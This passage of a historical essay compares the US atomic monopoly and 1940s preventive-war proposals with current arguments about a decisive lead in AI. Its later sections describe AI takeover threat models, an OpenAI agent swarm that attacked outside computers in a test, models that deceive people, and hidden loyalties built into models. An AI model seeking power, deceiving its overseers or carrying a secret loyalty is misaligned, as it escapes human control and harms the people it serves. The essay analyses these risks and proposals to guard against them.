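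4. Secrecy gives power to the people who hold the secrets. Groves could win arguments by telling opponents that they did not know the facts.
5. Public opinion can help cooperation, but it is easily misinformed. Many Americans believed in a single "atomic secret" that spies could steal, and a Soviet spy scandal in February 1946 reduced support for international control.
6. Technical experts can shape policy, though opponents will call them politically naive. Oppenheimer had more influence on the plan through the consultants' report than through his meeting with Truman, who disliked him.
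7. Governments muddle through. Truman himself did not know how many bombs he had, and was shocked in 1947 to learn how few there were.
8. A workable scheme is hard to agree on even when the negotiators are willing to compromise.
9. Trying to cooperate has costs. A government may lose bargaining power, offend its allies or reveal something useful. The Soviet secret police printed 30,000 copies of a translation of the official American account of the bomb project.

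Zaidi and Dafoe call the failure "overdetermined", meaning that it had more causes than were needed to produce it. Stalin was determined to have a bomb and would not accept foreign inspectors. Many American officials expected a long monopoly and saw little danger in an arms race. The two countries were also quarrelling over eastern Europe and Iran, and neither could find a sequence of steps toward international control that would be safe. Zaidi and Dafoe doubt that clearer or better-informed policymaking would have been enough. They think success would have required a very different situation, such as equal military strength, or Stalin dying early and more accommodating leaders replacing him.

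They also warn that this is a single case and that one large shock could have changed its outcome, so they put more weight on how people gathered information, formed beliefs and made decisions than on the talks' failure. The same caution applies to their own verdict, because nobody can rerun history without one cause to see whether the others would still have been enough.

### Would an earlier or better offer have worked?

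Bohr's proposal is the best case for earlier talks. In 1944 the United States and the Soviet Union were still allies against Germany, and Stalin did not begin his crash programme until August 1945. Soviet spies had already reported on the American project, so telling Stalin that it existed would have revealed little. At Potsdam in July 1945, Truman mentioned a powerful new weapon to Stalin but did not say that it was atomic. A frank approach might have reduced the suspicion that followed, but it would not have given the Soviet Union a bomb or made Stalin more willing to let foreigners inspect his country.

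Criticism of the veto clause by Wallace and others suggests that the United States could have offered better terms in 1946 by dropping the clause, pausing bomb production during the talks and offering to match each Soviet disclosure with one of its own. A pause would have reduced the American stockpile by only a few bombs, since it held just 13 at the end of 1947. The Soviet Union became more open to inspection late in 1946, which suggests that such an offer might have led to a limited agreement, perhaps creating something like the IAEA ten years early. Stalin would have been much less likely to let an international body own mines and run plants inside the Soviet Union.

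The Wilson Center cautions that Stalin's concessions do not show that he wanted a treaty, because he also had an interest in looking reasonable while his scientists worked on the bomb. Forty years later, Gromyko was certain that Stalin would never have given up building the bomb, and added that Stalin "well understood that Truman would not give up atomic weapons". If Gromyko was right, a better American offer would also have had to convince Stalin that Truman meant it.

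## Proposals to use the American atomic monopoly, 1945–1949

For four years after Hiroshima, only the United States had atomic bombs. While American diplomats were offering to give them up under international control, a few people in Britain and America argued that the United States should use its monopoly to impose order before the Soviet Union caught up. The English philosopher Bertrand Russell wanted it to use the monopoly to bring about a world government. James Burnham, who had predicted in 1941 that managers would rule the world's great states, now wanted an American empire.

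Both men thought that two hostile states with atomic bombs would sooner or later use them on each other. A war fought while only the United States had the bomb would be one-sided and far less destructive, and the threat of it might be enough to make Stalin accept outside control. But the monopoly would last only a few years, so the United States could not put off the decision.

### Russell's ultimatum

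On 1 September 1945 Russell wrote to a friend that the world could be saved only if the United States made war on Russia within two years and used the bomb to set up a world empire, though he "should not dream of advocating" this. Seven weeks later, in the magazine *Cavalcade*, he publicly recommended something close to it. The Western powers would form a confederation and press the Soviet Union to join. If it refused after time to reflect, Russell thought war would be justified, provided the confederation was democratic, could win without exhausting itself and aimed to make future wars less likely. He said elsewhere that members could keep their own systems of government, including socialism.

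Russell later concentrated on making the Soviet Union accept the Baruch Plan. Hayhurst (1991) counts at least twelve occasions between 1945 and 1949 on which he proposed pressuring the Soviets to do so.

Perkins (1994), in *Bertrand Russell and Preventive War*, distinguishes calling for war from threatening it, and threats the speaker expects to succeed from those he expects to fail. In Perkins's reading, Russell never publicly called for an unconditional attack, but grew more pessimistic during 1948, after communists seized power in Czechoslovakia and the Soviet Union blockaded Berlin.

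| Date | Place | What Russell recommended | Did he expect Soviet agreement? |
|---|---|---|---|
| October 1945 | *Cavalcade* | Join a confederation or face war | Did not say |
| December 1947 | Royal Empire Society | Join a Western alliance or face war | Probably |
| March 1948 | *The New Leader* | A threat of war | Offered "no opinion" |
| May 1948 | Private letter | A threat of war | No |
| June 1948 | *Dagens Nyheter*, a Swedish newspaper | An invitation to join, and stronger defences in Europe | Probably not |
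| November 1948 | Westminster School, London | A stronger Western alliance | Hoped that strength would deter a Soviet attack |

The harshest of these proposals is in a private letter, *BR to Walter W. Marseille, 5 May 1948*, in which Russell (1948) told an American correspondent that "Communism must be wiped out, and world government must be established". Military strategists had warned him that atomic bombs could not stop the Soviet army from reaching the Straits of Dover. He expected most of Western Europe's educated people to die in Soviet labour camps, and the first American bombs to fall on Western Europe because Russia was out of reach. He still thought war would be worthwhile, though he preferred to wait a few years if that would make it possible to defend Germany and Italy.

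The Westminster School talk caused more trouble at the time. Answering a question, Russell said there were three possibilities "if the present aggressive Russian policy was persisted in": war before the Soviet Union had the bomb, war afterwards, or submission. He dismissed submission and said the choice between the other two was clear. Nigel Lawson, a pupil who later became chancellor of the exchequer, remembered the talk as a plain argument for a nuclear attack. His impression is understandable, because the printed text says that the Western alliance "must impose itself upon the whole world", though it does not urge a nuclear attack.

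Blitz argues in *Did Russell Advocate Preventive Atomic War Against the USSR?* that Russell threatened war to prevent it, much as a police officer might threaten a suspect with the death penalty to get a confession. The analogy leaves out the millions of people who would have died for a refusal they had no part in. Russell accepted in 1959 that "you can't threaten unless you're prepared to have your bluff called".

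The public threat and the private letter were closer than they look, as an example with invented numbers shows. Suppose a war in 1948 would kill 10 million people, a later war between two nuclear powers would kill 100 million, and the later war has a 50 per cent chance of happening if nobody acts. Doing nothing would then lead to 50 million deaths on average, while the threat would lead to at most 10 million, even if the Soviet Union were certain to refuse. But if the later war has only a 5 per cent chance of happening, doing nothing would lead to 5 million deaths on average, and the threat is better only if the Soviet Union is more likely than not to give way. The case therefore depended mainly on the likelihood of the later war, which Russell could only infer from earlier wars and the failure to appease Hitler.

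George Kennan, the American diplomat who proposed patiently containing Soviet expansion, warned in 1947 that Soviet leaders might refuse to yield to threats, even when yielding was sensible, because they would lose prestige. Blitz regards Russell's failure to engage with Kennan as a weakness in Russell's case.

Russell later gave conflicting accounts of his position. In 1948 he correctly denied having urged immediate war, and in 1951 he admitted having once hoped that threats might work. In 1953 he called the story that he had supported a preventive atomic war "a Communist invention". Marseille published the letter the next year, and Russell then said he had forgotten his old views. In 1959 he told the BBC it was "entirely true" that he had advocated preventive war, and said he did not repent of it. His autobiography describes his 1948 position as a threat he expected to succeed, which does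 not fit the letter. Perkins suspects that Russell wanted to distract from the letter, while Blitz thinks he was honestly confused. Perkins has a good point, because the 1953 denial referred readers to the 1951 admission, so Russell can hardly have forgotten everything.

### Burnham's American empire

In *The Struggle for the World*, Burnham (1947) began by arguing that if two powers both have atomic bombs, the safest course for each is to strike first, because each knows that the other could destroy it at any moment and has the same reason to be afraid. He compared this situation to "a grenade with the pin already pulled". A single owner, he argued, would have much less reason to use the bomb.

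He agreed with the federalists that a world government would be the best owner, but he thought nobody could create one in time. States had almost never united voluntarily, and like Niebuhr he thought the founding of the United States was a poor precedent. A United Nations commission would be only a committee of sovereign states. Of existing countries, only the United States and the Soviet Union had the industry, scientists and population to hold a monopoly.

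Burnham wanted the United States to offer Britain and its dominions common citizenship and full political union, with "some hint of the black meaning of refusal". The two would then make the rest of Western Europe federate. India would govern itself but give the West guarantees over its defence and foreign policy. The United States would reward its friends with loans and machinery and punish its enemies with sanctions or bombs. It would leave its partners alone on most matters but never let a rival make atomic weapons. At home, it would outlaw the Communist Party. Burnham knew people would dislike the word "empire", so he called his plan "the policy of democratic world order".

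He admitted that people have no sure protection against a power that outweighs all others. But he thought American traditions, the country's reluctance to rule and the resistance of people who had lived under dictators would work against tyranny. He also thought the United States was too weak to impose totalitarian rule on the world. That weakness is hard to reconcile with his plan, because stopping every rival from building a bomb would require watching factories and laboratories everywhere, and a country with that power could use it for much else. The socialist critic Howe (1947) asked who belonged to the "we" that would keep the bomb, and noted that Franco's dictatorship in Spain would be eligible to join the empire.

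Burnham set no date for an attack and hoped the Soviet people would overthrow their government. But he expected the Soviet Union to have atomic weapons within about five years, and the United States could not have kept its monopoly without stopping the Soviet programme. Blackwell, in *A-Bomb Monopoly and Centenary*, reasonably counts him among the public advocates of preventive war.

The Spectator's *Marxism and the Atom* (1948) questioned Burnham's talk of "only alternatives". The United States and the Soviet Union went on to hold atomic weapons for more than forty years without using them on each other, an outcome he had ruled out. They came close enough to nuclear war in the Cuban missile crisis of 1962 that his fear was not foolish, but he treated a serious risk as a near certainty.

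### How many bombs?

Neither Russell nor Burnham could know how strong the United States was. According to the Federation of American Scientists' *U.S. Nuclear Stockpile Secrecy* (2010), Senator Brien McMahon, who had written much of the country's atomic energy law, complained in 1949 that only a few officials and officers knew whether it had five bombs, fifty or five hundred. The Department of Energy's *Declassification of Certain Characteristics of the United States Nuclear Weapon Stockpile* later gave these figures:

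| Year | Bombs built | Bombs in the stockpile |
|---|---|---|
| 1945 | 2 | 2 |
| 1946 | 7 | 9 |
| 1947 | 4 | 13 |
| 1948 | 43 | 50 |
| 1949 | 123 | 170 |

Gartner, in *U.S. strategic nuclear weapons*, gives higher numbers, from 6 bombs in 1945 to 235 in 1949. The military stored bombs in pieces, which may explain part of the difference. In April 1947 it probably had parts for seven bombs, none of them fully assembled. Factories did not mass-produce any bomb until March 1949, according to Norris, Cochran and Arkin.

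Delivering the bombs was also difficult. Each weighed about five tons, and a trained crew needed most of a day to assemble one. At the start of 1948 the air force had only about thirty bombers that could carry them, and the bombers needed bases in places such as Britain or Egypt to reach Soviet cities. In January 1949 General Curtis LeMay ordered his crews to make a practice attack on Dayton, Ohio, and none of them completed the mission as planned.

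The planners wanted far more bombs than they had. According to the Nuclear Secrecy Blog, about a month after Hiroshima the Army Air Forces asked for at least 123 bombs and preferably 466, when the United States had material for one or two. Broiler, a war plan of late 1947, called for 34 bombs on 24 cities. Halfmoon, in May 1948, called for the whole stockpile of 50 bombs on 20 cities, and Trojan, that December, for 133 bombs on 70 cities. Perkins describes Broiler and Trojan as plans for surprise attacks, but the planners assumed that the Soviet Union would already have started a war.

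In May 1949 a committee of officers under General Hubert Harmon estimated that the attack on 70 cities, if every bomber got through, would kill up to 2.7 million people and cut Soviet industrial capacity by 30 to 40 per cent. The committee concluded that the attack would not by itself make the Soviet Union surrender, and that the Soviet army could still overrun much of Western Europe and the Middle East. It also thought the bombing might unite the Soviet people behind their government.

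### What the monopoly obtained

Some American officials had expected the bomb to help them without a war. Gill, in *Cold War Origins*, cites the historian Gar Alperovitz's finding that Henry Stimson, the secretary of war, wanted to postpone European questions in 1945 until the bomb could strengthen American diplomacy. The bomb gained the United States very little in Eastern Europe. At a London conference in September 1945, the Soviet foreign minister, Molotov, joked about whether the American secretary of state had an atomic bomb in his pocket, and refused to change the Soviet-installed governments in Romania and Bulgaria. Communists took full control of Poland, Hungary and Czechoslovakia while the monopoly lasted.

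The Soviet Union blockaded West Berlin in June 1948, when the United States had about fifty atomic bombs and the Soviet Union had none. In July the United States sent some sixty B-29s to Britain, the same type of bomber that had destroyed Hiroshima, but none of them could carry an atomic bomb. Stalin did not shoot down the aircraft supplying the city, perhaps because he feared the bomb, or perhaps because he did not want a war with the United States whatever its weapons. He kept up the blockade until May 1949, by which time the airlift had fed West Berlin through a winter.

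During the atomic talks, the American monopoly gave the Soviet Union a reason to speed up work on its own bomb and to reject any treaty that would leave it behind the United States. Western Europe benefited more from the monopoly, which let the United States promise to defend its allies even after cutting its armed forces from 12 million people in 1945 to about 1.5 million in 1947. The United States and these allies founded NATO in April 1949.

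A lead in one weapon was therefore not a decisive strategic advantage in these years, although Bostrom has treated it as a possible route to a singleton. The United States could have destroyed many cities but could not have protected Paris or occupied Russia. The best counterargument is that the government had partly chosen this weakness. With a wartime effort, it might have had hundreds of bombs and a large army in Europe by 1948. But that force would have combined bombs with aircraft, soldiers and bases, and the government would have had to start building it years before most Americans saw any need for it.

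The American government also expected its monopoly to last longer than it did. In July 1948 the Central Intelligence Agency judged mid-1953 the most likely date for a Soviet bomb. American intelligence gave no warning of the Soviet test in August 1949, according to a War on the Rocks review of a history of atomic espionage. The American stockpile was far larger after the monopoly ended than during it, reaching 299 bombs in 1950 and 1,169 in 1953.

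### Principle, weakness or doubt

In *Nuclear Monopoly*, Quester asks what stopped the United States from attacking before 1949. According to Blackwell's summary, his answer is that a liberal democracy could not start a war of mass destruction in cold blood. President Truman's words support this. In July 1948, during the Berlin crisis, he refused to hand the bombs over to the military and told his advisers that the bomb "isn't a military weapon", because it killed women, children and unarmed people. NSC-68, a government strategy paper of April 1950, said that the shock of responsibility for a surprise attack would be "morally corrosive" and that many people would doubt whether the war was just. When the navy secretary, Francis Matthews, publicly suggested starting a war to compel peace in August 1950, the government disowned his speech, and Truman told the country that it did not believe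 in preventive war.

But Truman had ordered the bombing of two cities in 1945, and in September 1948 he told his defence secretary that he would use the bomb again if he had to. He therefore objected to starting a war, not to using the bomb once one had begun. The public seems to have made a similar distinction. Americans had accepted the bombing of Japan, but few voters would have welcomed a new war, and in early 1946 soldiers overseas protested because the army was not sending them home fast enough.

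The war plans and the Harmon committee's estimate are the main evidence that the American arsenal was too weak to force a Soviet surrender. According to NSC-68, too, an atomic attack would probably not have done so. Some officers pressed for an attack in the early 1950s, after the stockpile had grown, and both Truman and Eisenhower refused. Their refusals suggest that weakness was not the only obstacle, but the test is imperfect because the Soviet Union could by then have retaliated with its own atomic bombs.

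There were also doubts about what victory would achieve. The Americans would have had to govern a ruined Soviet Union or leave, and other countries could have built bombs later. According to Blackwell, Quester thinks a preventive war would have fallen well short of a permanent solution. People who did not expect a Soviet bomb until 1953 could also hope that a better option would appear before then. Blitz quotes the mathematician John von Neumann, who had no such doubts, as saying of the Soviet Union, "If you say why not bomb them tomorrow, I say why not today?"

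Moral objections to starting a war explain the lack of an American attack better than the lack of an ultimatum, because a government can threaten a war it would hate to start. American weakness and doubt better explain the lack of an ultimatum, since Stalin might well have refused it. War on the Rocks' *Lessons from Conflicts Between Nuclear and Non-Nuclear States* describes the political scientist Paul Avey's finding that leaders who challenge a nuclear power expect it to be held back by strategic limits rather than moral misgivings. Stalin said in 1946 that there were too few atomic bombs to decide a war. His spies later sent him figures on American uranium and plutonium production, so he may have known more about the size of the stockpile than most members of Congress.

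## Decisive advantage in AI, 2006–2026

The atomic monopoly gave the United States much less power than Russell and Burnham had expected. The philosopher Nick Bostrom has argued for two decades that a lead in AI could give its holder far more. In 2024 a former OpenAI researcher, the head of Anthropic and an American government commission each proposed that the United States or a group of democracies should secure that lead.

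### Bostrom's case for a single authority

Bostrom's note defining the singleton appeared in a journal in 2006. It lists problems that a world of many independent powers may be unable to solve, the most familiar being the arms race. Bostrom also worried about a rush to colonize space that would burn up its resources, and about evolutionary pressures that might lead humanity's descendants to a terrible outcome. Finally, one state or small group might gain a decisive lead in technology, use it to harm everyone else or seize enormous wealth, and perhaps then form a singleton of its own. Bostrom thought a singleton created beforehand could share the benefits more fairly, so on this point his argument favours an agreement over a race.

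Bostrom imagined that a singleton might enforce a few background rules to keep people safe and otherwise leave them to their own goals, rather than run a vast bureaucracy. A superintelligent machine could enforce those rules so discreetly that people would hardly notice. The inspectors in the United World Federalists' plan would have been much more visible.

Bostrom thought a singleton was more likely than not to form eventually, because human societies had grown from bands of hunters into chiefdoms, states and international organizations. The trend is less steady than he suggested. The United Nations began with 51 members and now has 193, mainly because empires broke up into separate states.

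### How a short lead could become a decisive one

In *Superintelligence* (2014), Bostrom explained how one project might get far enough ahead to rule. KatjaGrace (2014) summarizes the argument in a reader's guide, *Superintelligence 7*. In the historical races he examined, the leader was a few months to a few years ahead of the next project. Whether such a lead is decisive depends on how fast AI improves once it does AI research.

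Suppose two projects follow exactly the same path, with the second 13 weeks behind. If their systems' abilities double every year, the leader is about 1.2 times as capable as its rival. If they double every month, it is eight times as capable, and if they double every week, about 8,000 times. The second project could be undergoing its own intelligence explosion and still be too far behind to compete.

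Leaks would narrow the gap, because a rival that learned the leader's methods would not have to discover them itself. Bostrom also thought that if most of the necessary ideas were public, a small team might add the last ones. Governments could watch or take over a large project, but they might never find a small one that hid from the start.

The AI researcher Paul Christiano contributed an opposing view to the same guide. He argued that new technologies usually spread because their inventors earn more by selling them than by hoarding them. A small group that keeps an invention to itself, he wrote, will still do research more slowly than the rest of the world unless the invention makes it enormously more productive. Christiano estimated that a team with a budget of $1 billion would need about a 10,000-fold jump in productivity to outcompete everyone else. Even that would give it the equivalent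 of a $10 trillion budget, about an eighth of the world's output in 2014.

The leading companies' budgets have since grown far beyond a billion dollars. A project that spends $100 billion a year needs only a 100-fold jump to reach the same $10 trillion. But its closest competitors also have large budgets and may be making similar jumps. KatjaGrace adds that AI could outperform all of humanity without giving its maker control of the world, because different customers would use its copies for different purposes. AI companies sell access to their models, which fits this view. It would be a worrying sign if one of them stopped selling its best model and kept it for its own research.

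### Would the leader use its advantage?

The United States held an atomic monopoly for four years and never issued an ultimatum. Bostrom gave several reasons why a superintelligent AI might behave differently, and Dialogue Review's *Superintelligent takeover* restates them.

One is its attitude to risk. Suppose a government can stake all its resources, worth 100, on a bet that will either double them or lose everything. With a 51 per cent chance of winning, the bet is worth 102 on average. Almost any government would refuse, because losing its country would hurt far more than gaining a second one would help. An AI whose goal was simply to have as many resources as possible would accept.

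An AI would also have less to fear from its own side. People who plan to seize power must worry that allies will turn on them, whereas an AI might act as a single agent. Amodei gives some early evidence in his account of the swarm of OpenAI agents that attacked outside computers during a test. The agents behaved like a "fanatically devoted collective", and some sacrificed themselves for the group's success. But they were working on one task, and might not have stayed united through years of governing.

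Both of these reasons apply to an AI that makes its own decisions, whereas people who controlled a superintelligent system would still have human fears and rivalries. Bostrom's remaining reason, the harm and risk involved in acting, also applies to them. An American attempt to disarm the Soviet Union in 1948 would have killed huge numbers of people and probably still failed. If AI could disable every rival's weapons without hurting anyone, many of the moral and practical objections that restrained Truman would disappear.

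### Inventions that might demand surveillance

Bostrom's *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019) made a case for central authority that does not depend on anybody winning a race. It compared invention to drawing balls from an urn. Most have been white, meaning beneficial, and some have been grey. A black ball would be a technology that by default destroys the civilization that invents it, and nobody can put a ball back.

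Bostrom asked what would have happened if anyone could have set off an atomic bomb with a battery, a piece of metal and some glass. He thought it plausible that more than one person in a million would destroy a city if it were that easy, whatever the punishment. In a world of eight billion people, that would be more than 8,000 attackers.

His hypothesis is that if technology keeps developing, it will at some point make the devastation of civilization extremely likely unless the world leaves its "semi-anarchic default condition". In this condition, governments cannot reliably stop individuals from committing terrible crimes, and no authority can reliably make governments cooperate when their security is at stake. People and states also have a wide range of motives, including a few that are murderous. By devastation he means the death of at least 15 per cent of the world's population, or a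 drop in world output of more than half that lasts over a decade.

The remedy depends on the danger. Stopping thousands of people from building bombs at home would take extremely effective policing. A weapon that gave an advantage to whichever government struck first would require strong global governance, since governments would be the attackers. A virus that one person could make and that could kill billions would require both, because a single lax country would endanger all the others. Bostrom wrote that a country that refused to monitor its citizens would be a "delinquent member of the international community", even if it refused because its constitution protected their privacy.

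Bostrom described a possible form of the most intensive monitoring, in which everyone wears a "freedom tag" around the neck, with cameras and microphones that record all the time. AI checks the recordings and sends anything suspicious to human officers, who can question the wearer or send the police. He calculated that at about $140 per person a year, monitoring everyone in the world would cost less than 1 per cent of world output. The tags would record far more about people than the technocrats' energy certificates would have.

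Bostrom acknowledged that surveillance could protect despots from rebellion or let an intolerant majority hunt down people with unpopular beliefs. If an extreme ideology captured a world government, he wrote, it might be "game over for political progress". He gave no overall verdict and left open whether the hypothesis is true, though he thought it unreasonable to be confident that it is false. His argument shows that some inventions would justify measures that most people now find repellent, but it cannot show that such an invention exists. Some of the measures would have to be in place before the invention appeared, so governments would be asking people to give up their privacy because of a danger nobody had yet seen.

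### From Haldane to Bostrom

Bell and Taillandier place Bostrom in the tradition of transhumanism, the pursuit of radical human improvement through technology. They trace it from J. B. S. Haldane and J. D. Bernal through Julian Huxley and the futurist F. M. Esfandiary, who expected computer networks to make governments obsolete, to Max More, a libertarian who rejected the state altogether. Bostrom helped found the World Transhumanist Association in 1998, partly to make room for other political views. From 2005 to 2024 he directed the Future of Humanity Institute at Oxford.

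According to Bell and Taillandier, these thinkers believed that changing human nature would achieve more than reforming institutions, and that a scientific or economic elite should lead. They also put humanity's interests above those of nations. But Bostrom is a liberal who looks to AI and, unlike Haldane and Bernal, does not want to abolish capitalism or sovereign states. In 2002, though, he wrote that the need to prevent humanity's destruction overrides the usual rule against violating sovereignty. Bell and Taillandier see his singleton as a form of "technocratic internationalism" that would end with a benevolent and eventually non-human elite in charge.

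They acknowledge the limits of their study. It concentrates on six men in Britain and the United States, whom they chose partly because other writers already considered them important to transhumanism. Choosing them this way makes the study likely to find a continuous tradition. Bostrom certainly knew the interwar writers, since he discussed Haldane and Bernal in his 2005 history of transhumanism. But his note on the singleton cites recent authors on nanotechnology, space and social evolution, and none from the 1920s. The resemblance between his ideas and those of the interwar writers is therefore clearer than their influence on him, and neither would make his arguments wrong.

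### The case for winning first

In June 2024, Leopold Aschenbrenner, who had worked at OpenAI, turned the idea of decisive advantage into advice for the American government. *The Free World Must Prevail*, an essay in his online series *Situational Awareness*, argues that whoever leads in superintelligence will have a decisive military advantage. Aschenbrenner compared this to the Gulf War of 1991, when an American-led coalition, whose technology was decades ahead of Iraq's, defeated a large army in a hundred hours of ground fighting. He thought a lead of one to three years in superintelligence could be just as decisive.

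Like Anthropic, he also wanted the lead for safety, because it would give democracies a "margin of error". He believed only American leadership could produce an agreement to stop superintelligence from spreading to other countries.

Dario Amodei of Anthropic proposed that October, in the essay *Machines of Loving Grace*, that a coalition of democracies protect its supply of advanced chips, build AI quickly, and keep chips and chip-making equipment from its adversaries. The coalition would use AI to gain military superiority and share the benefits of AI with countries that supported it. Amodei expected that as more countries accepted this bargain, the holdouts would decide they were better off accepting it than competing. Clarence Streit had also hoped that a powerful union of democracies would attract the rest of the world, but his plan included an elected legislature and courts. Amodei's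 essay did not explain who within the coalition would control the AI.

In November 2024 the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, recommended a "Manhattan Project-like program" to reach AGI. The original Manhattan Project was a secret army operation, but the commission wanted to give private AI and data-centre companies long-term government contracts and the highest military priority for their supplies. The War Industries Board had similarly given favoured factories the first claim on steel in 1918. The commission offered little public evidence that China had a similar AGI programme.

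The proposals appeal to people who fear that a hostile autocracy could otherwise take the lead. *AI and nationalism are a deadly combination*, an essay critical of Amodei, lists some of the dangers he has described, including swarms of armed drones that select their own targets and a worldwide dictatorship that monitors everything people do. A democracy could also abuse such power, but it starts with elections, courts and newspapers that can expose the abuse. The Chinese Communist Party already runs a large surveillance state and answers to no voters. It would not help for a democracy to stop alone if China continued, and if somebody is going to gain a decisive advantage, most people would have better reason to hope that it is a democracy.

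This case depends on how close China is and on what a lead would be worth. In its paper on 2028, Anthropic finds that democracies are well ahead in computing power, which it calls the most important ingredient, but that Chinese laboratories are closer in the abilities of their models. Quaggin (2026), in *US lawmakers warn next revolution in AI race must be in America*, reported that lawmakers from both parties at a congressional hearing in June wanted to preserve the American lead.

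In *The Race to What?*, Bauschard (2026) doubts that such a lead would bring military domination, because countries also need factories, energy, engineers, minerals and allies, and a slightly better model supplies none of these. Supporters can answer that sufficiently advanced AI would design better factories and weapons, so a lead in models would become a lead in everything else. Bauschard anticipates this and asks why anyone should assume that the United States would still control an AI powerful enough to outweigh all other strengths.

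### Sabotage

A rival might also act before someone else gained a decisive advantage. In *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), Dan Hendrycks, director of the Center for AI Safety, former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt and technology executive Alexandr Wang argued that states would sabotage any project that seemed likely to dominate them. A state has reason to act whether it expects the project to succeed or to lose control of its AI, because either outcome could threaten the state's survival. It could start by spying, then secretly corrupt a model's training, and finally attack the project's data centres with malware or missiles.

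Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang compared the result to nuclear deterrence and called it "Mutual Assured AI Malfunction". They thought a Manhattan Project for AI would be a mistake because its enormous data centres would be easy to see and would alarm China. They still wanted the United States to compete in AI and make more chips at home. To keep deterrence stable, they suggested that governments make clear what they would attack and build data centres away from cities, so that an attack would kill fewer people.

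A supporter of racing can reply that sabotage is unreliable and dangerous. An AI breakthrough could happen unseen inside an ordinary data centre, whereas an atomic test releases radioactive particles that other countries can detect. If the intelligence explosion took only weeks, a rival might notice it too late. The leader could also keep copies of its model elsewhere and start again after an attack. Bombing a data centre in a country with nuclear weapons could start a nuclear war.

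Governments have sabotaged other countries' nuclear programmes before. Israel bombed an Iraqi reactor in 1981, and around 2010 a computer worm, widely attributed to the United States and Israel, wrecked about a thousand Iranian centrifuges. But neither Iraq nor Iran had nuclear weapons to retaliate with. The United States never attacked the Soviet bomb programme, even when no other country had nuclear weapons. These cases suggest that China and the United States would be more willing to secretly corrupt each other's training runs than to bomb each other's data centres. Secret sabotage might slow an AI race without ending it.

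Nuclear weapons also limit what the leading state could do. *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Perry World House, 2025) asks whether AGI would fundamentally alter the nuclear balance or mainly put destructive power in more hands. Unless the leading state could find a rival's missile submarines or shoot down nearly all of its missiles, the rival could still destroy the leading state's cities. The rival might threaten to do so before the leading state's advantage was complete.

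### Seizing power without soldiers

Even an unopposed lead could endanger the democracy that held it. In *The Adolescence of Technology*, Amodei (2026) wrote that AI would soon give humanity "almost unimaginable power" and that it was unclear whether political systems were mature enough to use it. *AI-Enabled Coups* (Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar, 2025) explained how a small group might take this power for itself.

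Rulers have always needed soldiers and officials to carry out their orders. In August 1991, Communist hardliners in Moscow failed to overthrow Mikhail Gorbachev partly because elite troops refused to storm the Russian parliament. H. G. Wells's fictional airmen won power because others depended on them in the same way. If AI could replace soldiers, officials and engineers, they could no longer stop a ruler by refusing to cooperate.

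Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar worry about three developments. Leaders might commission AI systems that are loyal to them personally instead of to the law. Someone inside a company might build a secret loyalty into a model, which could pass it on to the models it helps to create. Or a few people might get exclusive use of systems that are far better than anyone else's at planning, hacking and designing weapons. A president, a general or the head of an AI company could exploit any of these.

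This is a serious problem for plans to win first, because a single national project would give a few people control of the best systems. Davidson and his co-authors recommend making AI obey the law regardless of who gives the order, having outside experts check models for hidden loyalties, and giving several institutions access to the most powerful capabilities so that they can check one another. Supporters of a democratic lead can argue that a country with independent courts and a free press is more likely to adopt these safeguards, and that a long lead would give it time to do so. Armies also still consist mostly of people who could refuse an illegal order.

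The reply is reasonable as long as governments act before they hand policing and military command to machines. But a government in a race would face pressure to automate its forces quickly. It would also have a good excuse for secrecy, which would make a hidden loyalty harder to find.

### Amodei's turn to pacing

Amodei has proposed using a lead over China to gain time for safety work. In a February 2025 interview with ChinaTalk, he accepted that if the United States simply slowed down, China would overtake it. He suggested using export controls to build a lead. If the lead were two years, American companies might spend six months of it making their systems safe. He added that the plan might not work.

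Using a national lead for safety work would be hard because American companies also compete with one another. Suppose the leading company is 24 months ahead of China but only three months ahead of another American company. If it alone pauses for six months to work on safety, it falls three months behind the second company, which does no extra safety work. If both pause, the United States still leads China by 18 months. The country can therefore use its lead for safety only if its companies coordinate.

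By June 2026 Amodei no longer thought that transparency rules and export controls were enough. As the Toda Peace Institute explains, he wanted outside experts to test the most powerful models and governments to be able to block or withdraw them. The tests would cover cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of control and automated research that could make the other dangers grow faster.

In September Amodei called on the industry to slow the improvement of its models. He thought a pause would have made little sense in 2023, when models were too weak to teach researchers much about the risks of advanced AI. Current models can deceive people and attack computer systems, so he expected that an extra year or two could let researchers greatly reduce the danger. He feared that within six to twelve months a swarm like OpenAI's could take over the entire internet. His company committed to giving outside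 evaluators the same kind of access as employees, and he compared the evaluators to the supervisors regulators sometimes place inside banks. Companies would need government help to coordinate in some ways because the law restricts agreements among competitors.

In November, Amodei (2026) turned these ideas into principles for legislation in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*. Mowshowitz (2026) counts five in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*: risk assessments, testing and auditing, evaluators inside companies, a speed limit on AI that improves itself, and pacing across the industry. Under the speed limit, a company would wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to help build the next one.

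The American Enterprise Institute's *The US Can Slow Down AI and Stay Ahead of China* (2026) argues that if the United States slows down, it needs to secure matching restraint from China, because an unrestricted rival could catch up. Suppose AI could build a much stronger successor in 30 days. A company could go through twelve generations in a year, but only about three if it had to wait 90 days before starting each one. A foreign rival with equally good methods and no required wait would gain nine generations a year on that company, wiping out a six-generation lead in eight months.

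China has reason to be suspicious of such an offer. Amodei promised that the United States would keep its lead under coordinated pacing. In *US AI ‘slow down vs no moratorium’ is not real conflict*, Qi (2026) quotes Chinese experts who think that both sides of the American debate want to contain China and preserve American dominance. The Chinese Communist Party controls *Global Times*, which published the article, so it is better evidence of the official mood than of what Chinese negotiators would accept. Soviet officials had made a similar complaint about the Baruch Plan.

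American politicians disagree with Amodei for the opposite reason. Qi notes that Mike Johnson, the Speaker of the House, said a moratorium would make the country lose its edge over China and that AI companies could regulate themselves. Amodei had not asked for a moratorium. Sam Altman of OpenAI and Elon Musk supported his call to slow down, but Terry (2026), in *Dario Amodei Again Urges Congress to Regulate AI*, reported that people outside Anthropic received the November proposals coolly.

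Nobody outside the companies can easily tell how much of a lead there is to use up. Public tests compare released models, and a company may be using a better one internally. The acceleration Amodei describes is happening across the industry, which suggests that no developer has AI-driven research to itself. The lead of 12 to 24 months that Anthropic hopes for would belong to the United States and its allies as a group, and depends on policies they have yet to adopt in full. Evaluators inside the companies could see and compare unreleased models, but under Amodei's plan their job would be to check safety practices and report incidents, and would not include publishing who is ahead.

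## A single international authority for AI, 2023–2026

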